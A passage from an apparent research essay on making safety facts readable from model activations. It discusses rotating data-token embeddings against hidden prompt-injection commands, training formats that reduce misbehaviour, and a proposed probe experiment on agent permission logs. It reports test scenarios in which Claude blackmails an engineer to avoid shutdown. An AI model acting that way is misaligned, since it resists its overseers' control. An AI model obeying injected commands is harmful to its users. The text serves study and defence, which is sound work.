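| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 | 71.9 |

This is unusually direct evidence that training can make a safety-relevant fact easier to read from activations. But the training also changed how the model behaved, and some kinds of behaviour may be easier to predict than others. On HarmBench, for example, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. On SORRY-Bench the share hardly changed, but the reward for length produced about two thirds of the probe's improvement there. Anwar and colleagues also changed the text the model writes for itself, not the format of the text it learns from, so whether annotated training text would have a similar effect is still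 unknown.

### Separating instructions from data

An agent that reads an email has to treat it as information, even if the email contains a command. Developers often put special tokens around each part of the input to mark it as instructions or data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the marking into the model's input vectors. It divides the vector of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The word "delete" then has one vector in an instruction and another in an email. The surrounding software labels which parts are data, so an attacker can't change a token's role by writing a fake marker into the email.

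Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Compared with using special tokens in the same models, the rotation reduced the average success rate of commands hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. It helped less against users who openly tried to override the model's rules, and made no difference on one of the four benchmarks for such attacks.

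Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated instructions from data perfectly at the input, but the rotation already encodes the difference there, so the later layers are more informative. In those layers, the distinction remained clearer than in the model with special tokens, where it took several layers to emerge.

An earlier method adds a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them. Probes also separated the two roles perfectly at the input of that model, but the advantage faded in later layers. The model followed hidden commands almost as often as the one with special tokens. A marker can therefore make a fact perfectly readable at the input but have little effect on what the model does.

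The rotation affects behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues gave the tokens of a hidden command the vectors for instructions, the model followed the command almost twice as often. They also trained a probe to detect whether the model treats a token as part of an instruction. The probe classified 39% of the tokens in hidden commands as instructions in the model with special tokens, and 15% in the model with the rotation. This comparison is less convincing because the probe's training examples of data were also rotated, so it may have partly learned to detect the rotation.

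An overseer already knows each token's role because the software assigned it. These experiments are useful because they compare several ways of marking a known fact, and test both whether a probe can read that fact and whether the model uses it.

### Documents, stories and advice

Developers also choose between formats when they train models to behave well. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several formats in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

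Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the test, in which the AI resists the temptation. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of cases similar to the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

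The advice worked mainly because of its content. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Other comparisons come closer to changing only the format. Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents about the constitution and converted each one into a question and answer with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it than models trained on the questions and answers, although the two formats gave similar results on open-ended questions. Adding descriptions of tools to safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the requests didn't require tools. Training on a combination of documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the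 rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less success with another model. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in tests that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

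These results all measure behaviour or knowledge of the constitution, not legibility. A model could learn to stay within its permissions without making them easier to detect with a probe. The results also suggest that annotations in one kind of text may not affect how a model processes another, so a test of the proposal needs to cover several formats.

### An experiment with agent logs

A direct test could use simulated logs of an agent that handles files. A program keeps track of the permissions, so it knows whether each request is authorised. Here is a short example:

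```
09:00  permission granted: edit budget.txt
09:05  request: edit budget.txt    result: edited
09:10  permission withdrawn: edit budget.txt
09:15  request: edit budget.txt    result: declined
```

The two requests are identical, so a model has to use the earlier lines to tell them apart. In the annotated version, a state token, `authorised` or `unauthorised`, follows the request in a random 15% of steps. Labelling every step could teach the model to rely on the labels, as it did in chess.

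The experiment needs at least three versions of the same logs: one without annotations, one with correct labels, and one with the same labels shuffled among the annotated steps. The shuffled version shows whether the extra tokens help by themselves. Information about the permissions helps a model predict the correct labels but not the shuffled ones.

Tracking permissions also helps the model predict the ordinary log, because permissions affect whether the agent declines. The benefit of the labels could therefore shrink with more data, as it did in chess, so the experiment should vary the number of logs and how often permissions affect the result. Labels will probably help most with facts that are important to an overseer but rarely change the text.

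If the agent always obeys its permissions, a probe for authorisation might only detect that the agent is about to decline. To tell the two apart, the logs need some authorised requests that the agent declines, perhaps because a file is locked, and some unauthorised requests that it carries out, perhaps during drills in which it carries out every request. Training on drills might make a model less careful elsewhere, as other narrow training has done, so this experiment should be limited to small research models.

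All versions should start from the same pretrained model, because a model trained only on logs could not read prose. The first test is to train a new linear probe on each model's activations at the end of the request, using logs without annotations. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because if 2% of actions are unauthorised, a probe that always outputs "authorised" is right 98% of the time. In one experiment in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a probe with 88% accuracy detected only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of its positive predictions were right.

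The annotated model should also have to outperform a simpler method, which is to add a question after the request. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that asking a model to classify its input made probes for malicious requests transfer better between datasets, even when the categories were just A and B. If such a question makes permissions equally readable in the model without annotations, there is little reason to change the training text.

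The second test describes the same events in prose, such as "She asked the agent to update the budget, although she had withdrawn its access that morning." One should try the probe trained on the logs without retraining it, and also train a new probe on the prose. If only the new probe worked, the annotations would still help, but an overseer would need new labels for every format. Balancing the formats in a probe's training data doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on other data. For example, Devbunova's improved probe for recognizing tests classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

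In the third test, the researcher intervenes by copying activations between two logs that differ only in whether the owner withdrew permission for the file the agent is asked to edit or for another one. The agent should switch between editing and declining. Copying activations only at the request may not be enough, because the model can still attend to the earlier lines, so the researcher should also copy them at every position from the changed line onwards. As a control, copying activations between logs that differ only in an irrelevant detail should not change the action.

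The proposal would fail its basic test if correct labels made permissions no easier to read than shuffled ones. If the model without annotations caught up after a realistic amount of training, the labels would be unnecessary. A model might also write the state token correctly when asked, even though probes on unannotated text did no better than before. The token would then be useful for querying the model, but it would not have made the activations easier to read.

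If the interventions changed nothing, the probe could still serve as an alarm, but it would not show what the agent bases its decisions on. Researchers should also repeat the tests after reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks, because an advantage that disappears then would be of little use in practice. The most damaging result would be a probe or state token that works when the agent respects its permissions but fails in the drills, because the overseer most needs to detect unauthorised actions.
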